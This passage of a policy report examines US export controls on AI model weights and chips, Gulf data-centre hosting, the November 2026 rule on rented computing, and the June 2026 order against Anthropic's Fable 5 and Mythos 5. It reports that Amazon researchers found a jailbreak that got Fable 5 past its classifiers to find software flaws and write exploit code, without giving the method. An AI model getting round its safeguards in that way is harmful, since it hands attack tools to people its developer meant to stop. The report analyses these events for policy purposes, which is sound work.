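| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation consistent with distillation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that collects Claude's answers would find few about advanced hacking to learn from. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into training K3 for hacking, and nobody outside the company knows how much of K3 came from Claude. The results are therefore better evidence of the gap between two models than of the limits of distillation.

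UK AISI had also estimated earlier that open models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. K3 can already do some damage. If its true success rate on the simulated network is one in ten, 20 independent attempts would have about an 88 percent chance of at least one success, although a real network would have defenders who might notice the first attempt.

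### What remains for a weight control to protect

Critics can fairly say that the 2025 rule restricted the wrong thing. BIS controlled model weights but deliberately left API access open, and Chinese companies are known to have used the API. To control that use, BIS would have to require licenses for remote access to models, as it briefly did with Anthropic in June 2026.

Distillation also makes it more likely that a closed model would still need an export licence after an equally capable open model was available to download. BIS compared open and closed models by the computation used to train them, and a company that distils needs less computation to reach the same level of ability.

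Defenders can answer that the value of stolen weights lies in the gap that distillation leaves. If distillation gets a rival to within six months of the frontier, stealing the weights gains it those six months, plus whatever the safeguards were holding back. The table suggests that the safeguards hold back a lot in hacking, one of the abilities governments most want to contain. Better defences against distillation would widen the gap and give a rival more reason to steal the weights.

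Outsiders cannot distil a model that the developer has not released, so theft is the main way to get its abilities early. This is a stronger argument for guarding weights than for licensing their export, because developers usually keep unreleased models at the home site, where the 2025 rule imposed no security conditions. At a host site, the licence would protect released models, and a thief there would gain mainly the abilities that customers cannot access.

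## Gulf data centres: weights hosted abroad under chip licences

American companies already run AI models in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and plan much larger data centres there and in Saudi Arabia. Local companies close to the two governments build many of these sites and will own some of the chips. BIS never enforced its licence requirement for weights, but since 2023 exporters have needed a BIS licence to send advanced AI chips to either country. Officials have used the chip licences to set conditions for the sites.

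### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. American officials had worried about G42's dealings with Chinese companies such as Huawei, and G42 had promised before the deal to phase out Chinese hardware.

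The companies also signed a binding security agreement, which they had worked out in consultation with both governments. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. He expected a later phase of the deal to include exports of chips and possibly model weights. He said weights could not yet be encrypted while a model was running, and he thought a solution was at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre for chips and weights that few people could enter.

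Axios reported that by December 2024 BIS had licensed chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the licences it received under President Biden had let it assemble the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400. Microsoft said it used its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and its own laboratories.

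A chip can't run a model unless the weights are in its memory, so Microsoft's statement is good evidence that closed American weights are already in the Gulf. Microsoft did not say which versions. A model a year behind the frontier would be worth much less to a thief than the newest one.

This history also supports the claim that export controls influence where companies keep weights. Microsoft could host more models in the UAE only as BIS approved more chips. But officials can use the same controls to increase the number of copies abroad as easily as to reduce it, and in 2025 they allowed many more chips.

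### The 2025 agreements and Stargate UAE

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, under a new technology agreement between the U.S. and UAE governments (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). According to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand at full capacity. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for American chips and other technology.

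The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. The partners said when they announced it that G42 would build the site and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. In September 2026 the first 200 megawatts were still due to start running before the end of the year.

It is less clear who will own the chips. A draft agreement that Reuters described in May 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's leading chip. If each needs about 2.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would draw 84 megawatts, less than half of the site's first 200 megawatts. The partners would need further licences to fill even that part of the site.

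The 2025 weight rule treated American and Emirati hosts very differently. Stargate UAE combines an Emirati builder with American operators, so lawyers would have had to work out who held the weights.

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. If those models run on site, OpenAI will have to store their weights there. It could instead keep its newest model in the United States and send only the answers to Abu Dhabi, which would add a short delay for users. OpenAI's choice is not publicly known.

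The war with Iran has complicated these plans. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that Emirati officials were revising it. Four of them said a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single campus. Officials are also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

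A missile that destroys a host site does not give anyone the weights, and the developer still has the original. But hosting copies at more sites could make theft easier. If OpenAI ran the same model at five sites instead of one, it would have to guard five copies, at sites with separate staff and networks. An underground site would be harder to enter, but an administrator who works there could still steal the weights.

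Saudi Arabia's main project belongs to Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The Commerce Department gave Humain the same allowance as G42 in November 2025. In September 2026 Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and planning more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. Much less is public about security at its sites or which models they will run.

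### Why the chip licence became the lever

Because the weight rule was not enforced, a developer did not in practice need permission from BIS to store weights in Abu Dhabi. It still needed chips to run them, and BIS could refuse to license the chips.

A chip licence can also govern how the chips are used after shipment. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report the views of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Its members thought it "quite doable" to attach access conditions to chips for overseas data centres, such as approved locations, user screening and auditable records. They thought restricting foreigners' use of chips inside the United States would be legally harder.

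Licensing chips gives the US government more leverage than licensing weights, because a large cluster arrives in stages over months, while a developer can send weights in hours and leave little trace. If G42 broke its promises about the first 35,000 chips, the government could withhold the next batch.

A chip licence controls weights only indirectly. Unless the licence says otherwise, a developer can load a far more powerful model onto approved chips without asking BIS again. BIS also loses much of its influence once a host has all the chips it wants, or can buy good enough ones from China.

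BIS had tried to make such conditions routine. In October 2024 it extended its validated end user programme to data centres, so that an approved site could receive chips under a general authorisation instead of individual licences. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), operators might have to give BIS details of their customers and security measures, and the host government had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes the aim as high standards of physical and cyber security in return for less paperwork.

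The January 2025 rule divided the data-centre scheme into national and universal authorisations and added the security conditions in Supplement No. 10. *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still included those conditions in August 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the November 2026 rule then removed the scheme. If Gayed is right, BIS now has to set security terms one licence at a time, and the public can no longer read a standard list of them.

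### The security terms that are public

Neither BIS nor the companies have published the Gulf licences in full. The known terms come from company statements, press reports and government announcements.

| Subject | What is known | Where it comes from | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Microsoft considered a restricted area for chips and weights | Company plan | Microsoft |
| Entry to the site | Microsoft must keep out staff from countries under a US arms embargo and people on the Entity List | Export licence, 2024 | Microsoft, which answers to BIS |
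| Encryption | Smith said in 2024 that no method yet protected weights in use | No published term | Unknown |
| Staff vetting | Checks on past employers and a programme against insider threats | Supplement No. 10, for validated sites only | Outside assessor and BIS |
| Audits and reports | G42 and Humain must meet security and reporting requirements, whose details are not public | Export approvals, 2025 | Commerce Department |
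| Chinese equipment and partners | G42 promised to phase out Chinese hardware, and the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China | Company promise and government agreement | Microsoft and the two governments |
| Customers | G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and stop Chinese firms from training models with it | Contract with Microsoft | G42, then Microsoft |

The consequences of breaking a term depend on whether it comes from a licence, a contract or a government agreement. If Microsoft let an excluded person into the site, BIS could fine the company or refuse its next licence. If G42 broke its contract, Microsoft would have to go to arbitration, and it might hesitate to accuse a partner in which it has invested $1.5 billion. Washington would treat a breach of the government agreement as a diplomatic matter and weigh it against its military bases and Emirati investment.

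Verification is the least certain part. The companies do much of the checking themselves, and American inspectors would need the UAE's cooperation, which they could not count on if its government wanted the weights. The problem is unusually direct because Sheikh Tahnoun both controls the host company and advises the state on national security.

### More copies or better guards

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States and close democratic allies should host the largest clusters, because elsewhere the weights might be stolen or the host might seize the site. In July 2024, two Republican House committee chairs, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before Microsoft's deal advanced to transferring chips and weights.

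China is not the only possible thief. The UAE could also take the weights for its own use.

Supporters of the deals often address chip diversion rather than weight theft. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that fears of diversion were exaggerated because server racks stand eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector can simply count them. That is a good reply to people who fear that chips will disappear from Abu Dhabi, but counting racks would not reveal whether someone had copied the weights.

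A stronger argument for the Gulf sites is that a well-run one in Abu Dhabi may be better protected against criminals and dishonest employees than some American sites that hold the same weights. The licence for Microsoft's Gulf site restricts who may enter, while no export rule sets such a condition for a data centre in Texas.

The Abu Dhabi site is usually an addition to American sites, not a replacement for one, so comparing their security doesn't settle the matter. The weights also stay in California, and the copy abroad gives thieves a second target, however well guarded. Stricter terms abroad reduce the extra risk, but they lower the total risk only if the developer would otherwise have put the copy somewhere less secure.

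Supporters of the deals can fairly argue that, without American chips, the Gulf states could have turned to Huawei and Chinese models, and the United States would then have had no say over security or over the UAE's ties to China. This is a serious foreign policy argument for the deals, but it does less to justify storing the newest weights in the Gulf, because American companies could supply chips and older or open models there and run their frontier models in the United States.

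Little public evidence exists on how well the terms have worked. No theft of weights from a Gulf site is publicly known, but a successful spy would try to hide the theft. The further approvals in 2025 suggest that officials were satisfied with the safeguards, but only weakly, because the UAE was also offering large investments in American data centres. A government that grants access partly in return for investment will find it harder to refuse the next licence over a weak audit alone.

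### What a thief needs to run a stolen model

Defenders of export controls also argue that stolen weights can't be used without hardware to run them, so chip restrictions make theft less valuable even when they don't prevent it. How much less valuable depends on what the thief wants to do with the weights.

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would have 1,000 gigabytes of weights. Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its current Blackwell line, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them hold 1,128 gigabytes. That leaves little room for the working data of each conversation, so 16 chips would be more comfortable.

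Suppose each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second by working on many requests at once. The 16 chips then produce 16,000, enough for the thief to run 320 AI agents day and night at 50 tokens a second each, which is faster than any human types. An intelligence service that wanted the model for hacking or weapons research might need no more than that, and no chip control will keep 16 chips away from a major state.

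Serving the public takes far more chips. If 100 million people each use 5,000 tokens a day, the service must produce 500 billion tokens a day, or about 5.8 million a second. Demand is uneven, so the operator might plan for twice the average. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, that takes about 11,600 chips, more than 700 times as many as the secret project needs.

China could obtain even this many chips. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing H200 exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The service in the example would need little more than 1 percent of those H200s. Beijing has approved imports selectively, so actual deliveries may be much smaller.

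Licences for these chips limit exports to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register (2026). Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify compliance with such conditions inside China, where shell companies can hide the real user and chips can be moved after import.

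A Chinese company might not need extra chips to run a stolen model. If it already serves 100 million people with its own model, it can load a stolen one of similar size onto the same machines. Its chip supply would limit how many people it could serve, but wouldn't stop it from giving them the better model. The company would still risk exposure, because outsiders might recognise the stolen model from its answers.

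Chip controls also make theft more attractive in one respect, because stolen weights let a thief skip the training that requires the most chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned about this "compute shortcut". Running the example model takes 16 chips, while training a model at the 2025 rule's threshold would take 30,000 chips for months.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until recently, a thief without enough chips could also have rented them abroad. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company could use advanced chips that someone else owned, although it needed a licence to receive the same chips itself, even at a subsidiary outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause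 Has Limits* (2026) notes that BIS restated this licence requirement in May 2026.

The rule of 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. BIS decides each application individually, and it exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

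"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Operators must add up the chips across data centres linked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster.

The limit is well suited to stopping someone from training a large model, because 760 chips, at 400 trillion useful operations a second each, would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. It is less suited to stopping someone from running a stolen model on rented chips. On the assumptions above, 760 H200s could run about 15,000 agents or serve 6.5 million people a day.

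A company could also rent below the limit at several unconnected sites. Tang and Tran's working group warned before the rule existed that customers might divide a sensitive job among about ten clusters. A training run is difficult to divide because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Serving a finished model is much easier to divide, since each group of 16 chips can answer its own users. But the thief would have to put a copy of the stolen weights at every rented site, where the operator might find it.

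The rule mostly keeps the existing arrangement for the Gulf. It restores the pre-2025 chip licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the US can still receive chips in those last five countries without a licence if the exporter files reports. The exemption does not depend on how well the company guards its data centre.

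The rule may also make host sites slightly safer for American weights. When a data centre rents chips to a Chinese company, the company's employees get accounts, technical contacts and a reason to visit. With fewer such customers, an intelligence service has fewer legitimate ways in. But the rule's limit is based on computing power, and a spy posing as a customer needs very little of it.

Control over this policy has also shifted. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen that happen before (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Officials who also handle investment and diplomacy may treat security at a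 host site as part of a larger deal, as they did with the UAE in 2025.

Data centres that already rent significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable, so operators may challenge them before anyone can measure how many Chinese customers have left.

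## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Chip licences apply to machines that a company ships abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same body of law to issue an order covering two AI models that people accessed over the internet, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the US government had never before enforced an export control on access to a model. Officials withdrew the order after 18 days, by which time Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised closer cooperation. The order had little effect on whether anyone could steal the weights.

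### From release to shutdown in three days

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced an earlier Mythos model, offering it only to selected companies, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their software before hackers exploited them. On 9 June it released two products built on a single new model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

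Classifiers are among the most important safeguards. These smaller AI systems check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round such safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the finding, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had several calls with senior officials, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

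At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular items or recipients. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model outside the United States or releasing it to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. US citizens and green-card holders were unaffected. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

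Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, without a licence, but still needed one for Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

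### Conflicting accounts of the reasons

Both sides agree that the order followed Amazon's finding, but they disagree about how serious the finding was and how Anthropic responded. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, defended the order on X. Another official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

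Anthropic replied on the evening of the order in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The next day, Semafor reported suspicions of Chinese access in Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Early outside assessments included Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*.

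| Disputed point | Administration | Anthropic | Outside observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious the jailbreak was | Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon operable | It exposed minor, known flaws that other public models also find | A security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research, Hoefer reports |
| What happened before the letter | Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused | Officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak | Rozenshtein found the facts murky |
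| Why officials acted | They feared use by foreign military intelligence | It believed there had been a misunderstanding | Just Security found it unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic |
| Whether a China-linked group had access | One unnamed source told Albergotti that officials suspected it | The White House never raised it | Hoefer pointed out that the claim had a single source |

Some observers suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied any connection, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

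Anthropic has the better evidence on the jailbreak itself. It later tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one. If Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, can do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 denied an attacker very little on that task. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. According to a person close to the company, the government had also tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

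The tests don't show that the underlying model was harmless. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards, and Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of them. Officials therefore had reason to worry about the model, even if Amazon's finding was weak evidence that anyone had unlocked those abilities.

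Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic argued on the first ground, which BIS had also used in its 2025 rule when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. The second is easier to apply because officials don't have to track what every rival model can do, but it could justify controls on almost any frontier model. Lutnick did not publicly choose between the two grounds.

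The reported Chinese access is the part of the story closest to theft, but the evidence for it is thin, and neither of the two accounts involves stolen weights. Albergotti's source said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, but it was unclear which group, how it got access or how the White House found out. Fortune describes the suspicion as a belief that such a group had already used Amazon's jailbreak.

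If a Chinese group did get access, it was already breaking Anthropic's rules, which bar people in China from using its products. The group would have had to hide its location or use someone else's account. A new rule against foreign users would not have stopped it unless Anthropic could recognise them, so the shutdown worked only because it cut off all users.

### Whether using a model over the internet is an export

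Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

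The second provision was a poor fit for a worldwide order. "Is informed" letters are common in the chip trade, but they usually restrict sales to particular customers in China. Lutnick cited a danger from a few countries but required a licence for users in every country. A defender could answer that a Chinese officer can easily pose as a customer in Canada, but that would be a better reason to check suspicious customers than to ban all Canadians.

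Another, more basic problem was that someone in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives only the answer, which the model computes in a data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had left rented computing outside the export rules for a similar reason: the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, yet Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026 because it could not check this.

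BIS applied the same reasoning to finished software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A foreign user who runs a program on an American server has not received an export of that program. But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context". Rozenshtein explains how the government might make such a claim about a model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build controlled hacking tools might itself be an export.

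That theory would cover some dangerous answers, but it does little to justify a ban on using Fable 5 to draft a contract. It also doesn't match Lutnick's order, which controlled the models rather than particular answers. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick did not identify which controlled items the models were needed to develop or use.

The government could also argue that giving access to a model releases its technology, because rivals can distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rules exclude object code. By the same logic, ordinary use of a chatbot should not count as an export just because a rival might distil it.

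Congress seems to have doubted that BIS had this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power, since legislators sometimes pass laws to settle a doubt, but BIS would have had clearer legal authority with the bill in force. When BIS restricted rented computing in November, it attached the licence requirement to the chips, which do go abroad.

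No court has decided whether the order was lawful. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion has employees in Canada and had built its platform around Fable 5. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

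The government can therefore make the same claim again. The next company to receive such a letter will have to decide quickly whether to obey and, facing criminal penalties, would probably do so before challenging the order, as Anthropic did. If officials then lift the order within weeks, a court may never rule on the claim.

### The order and the risk of theft

Lutnick did not require Anthropic to guard the weights better. Switching a model off for customers doesn't delete the weights, so a hacker who could have copied them on 11 June could probably have copied them on 13 June. The thief would also have gained more than a jailbreak offers, because the classifiers are separate programs and a copy of the weights alone would not include them.

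Foreign military intelligence, the danger Lutnick named, could gain access to the model by posing as a customer or by stealing the weights. The shutdown blocked only the first route, and Anthropic does not promise in its own security standard to stop a state that targets the company specifically.

Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of frontier models from companies such as Anthropic never leave the United States. This general claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it uses chips in the UAE to offer Anthropic's models. But no foreign copy of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is publicly known, and the models had been out for only three days. Reddie's wider point holds in this case: the government was controlling who could use the models, without changing who possessed them.

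The order was relevant to theft in two smaller ways. First, Anthropic would have needed a licence to place a new copy of the weights at a host site abroad, the kind of transfer the 2025 rule was meant to govern. No plan for such a transfer is publicly known. Second, the order covered foreign employees, some of whom may have had access to the weights. But Lutnick exempted all of them after two weeks, and the published wording of the exemption contains no security condition. A longer exclusion might have left Anthropic without some of the researchers it needed to fix the safeguards.

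A letter limited to the weights would have been easier to defend in law and much less disruptive for the public. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. Customers would have kept their access, since they never receive the weights. BIS could have granted licences for foreign staff and foreign sites on condition that Anthropic either store the weights on better protected machines or reduce the number of people able to copy them. But such a letter would not have addressed Amazon's jailbreak, which was the problem officials wanted to solve.

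### What Anthropic promised

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not elaborate. Four days later, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models as the reason for fully withdrawing the restrictions, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

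By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also published four commitments on the day the controls ended:

| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | Does it mention protecting weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Let government partners test new frontier models and their safeguards early | No |
| Sharing information | Tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse | No |
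| Joint research | Provide staff and computing power for government testing and AI security research | No |
| A common industry standard | Work towards a voluntary "security and evaluation standard" for frontier developers | No, although a security standard could cover them |

Only the fourth might lead to better protection for weights. Anthropic promised to contribute evaluations, tools and best practices to the standard, but did not say whether the standard would deal with hackers, insiders or host sites. The government has not published the protocols that Lutnick mentioned, so a private promise about weights is possible, though nothing public suggests one.

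It is also unclear how much the order achieved. Anthropic says that the commitments partly reflect work it was already doing with the government, including nearly two years of pre-release testing. It had also been helping officials develop their approach for about ten weeks, starting well before the letter. The new classifier is the clearest result of the order, but according to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

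Still, the speed of the response offers defenders of licensing some encouragement. Within 18 days of the letter, a leading developer had changed its product and publicly promised staff, computing power and early access. The order may also have influenced a competitor. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer, at the government's request, initially limited its new models to a small group of trusted partners. If BIS can get a new classifier this quickly, it might also be able to get tighter control over who can copy the weights.

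A weakness in that inference is that Lutnick's leverage came from cutting Anthropic off from its customers. The company lost sales and goodwill each day Fable 5 was unavailable, which gave it a strong reason to settle. A licence requirement for storing weights in Abu Dhabi would put much less pressure on a developer, which could refuse the conditions and serve the same customers from Texas. The episode is therefore better evidence of what a government can extract by switching off a product than of what BIS could get by controlling where companies keep copies.

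### The cost to lawful users

Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. They lost access for almost 19 days, without warning or a transition period. Some of those affected were defending computer networks, which was the purpose of Mythos 5. CEPA argues that an order designed to stop cyberattacks hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. Some disruption continued after access returned, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

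Customers also learned that the government could cut off a model overnight. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Axios that he expected them to see the same risk in future models from OpenAI and Google (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them. He also doubts that the alternative to controls, a technical fix to the safeguards, would be permanent.

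These drawbacks are a strong argument against using export law to control access, but a much weaker one against requiring a licence to export weights, since the 2025 rule did not restrict customers' access. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues more broadly against software export controls, on the ground that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The shutdown suggests that closed models are an exception, because the developer is a chokepoint and can stop serving a model within hours. A government loses that chokepoint if someone steals the weights, so an official who values the power to switch models off has a strong reason to care about theft.

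### Use of the power since June

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order at a congressional hearing. He said that it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that such letters do not require their review. Lutnick could therefore withdraw a model from the world market with fewer checks than an ordinary licence application receives, since the State, Defense and Energy departments review those applications.

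Kessler pointed companies to the voluntary process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which lets developers share models with the government up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not use it. That threat makes the process less voluntary in practice and may let officials influence a release without sending another letter.

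As of early December 2026, no second letter restricting an AI model is publicly known. This is limited evidence that BIS has not sent one, because the letters are private and the public learned of the first only when Anthropic announced it. A company that received a letter before releasing a model could comply without any customer noticing. The Commerce Department's main public export measure on AI since the June letter has been the November rule on chips for data centres abroad, which CyberScoop covered in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

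BIS also did not publicly return to export controls on Fable 5 in July, when the White House accused Moonshot of distilling the model. Distillation by a Chinese rival threatened the American lead more directly than Amazon's jailbreak had, and it depended on access that officials had just shown they could shut off. They talked about sanctions on Moonshot instead, and left Fable 5 available to everyone else.

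## How the Soviet Union got Western technology despite export controls

Little is publicly known about which AI secrets foreign states have stolen. Much more is known about Soviet theft from the West, because in 1981 a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, codenamed Farewell, gave French intelligence about 4,000 KGB documents on how Moscow collected foreign science and technology. France shared them with the United States. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) is a first-hand account by a White House technology policy official who proposed using the documents to supply the KGB with faulty goods.

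Western governments coordinated their export controls against the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, founded in 1949. By the mid-1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), and each government enforced the lists through its own licences.

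### Two Soviet programmes

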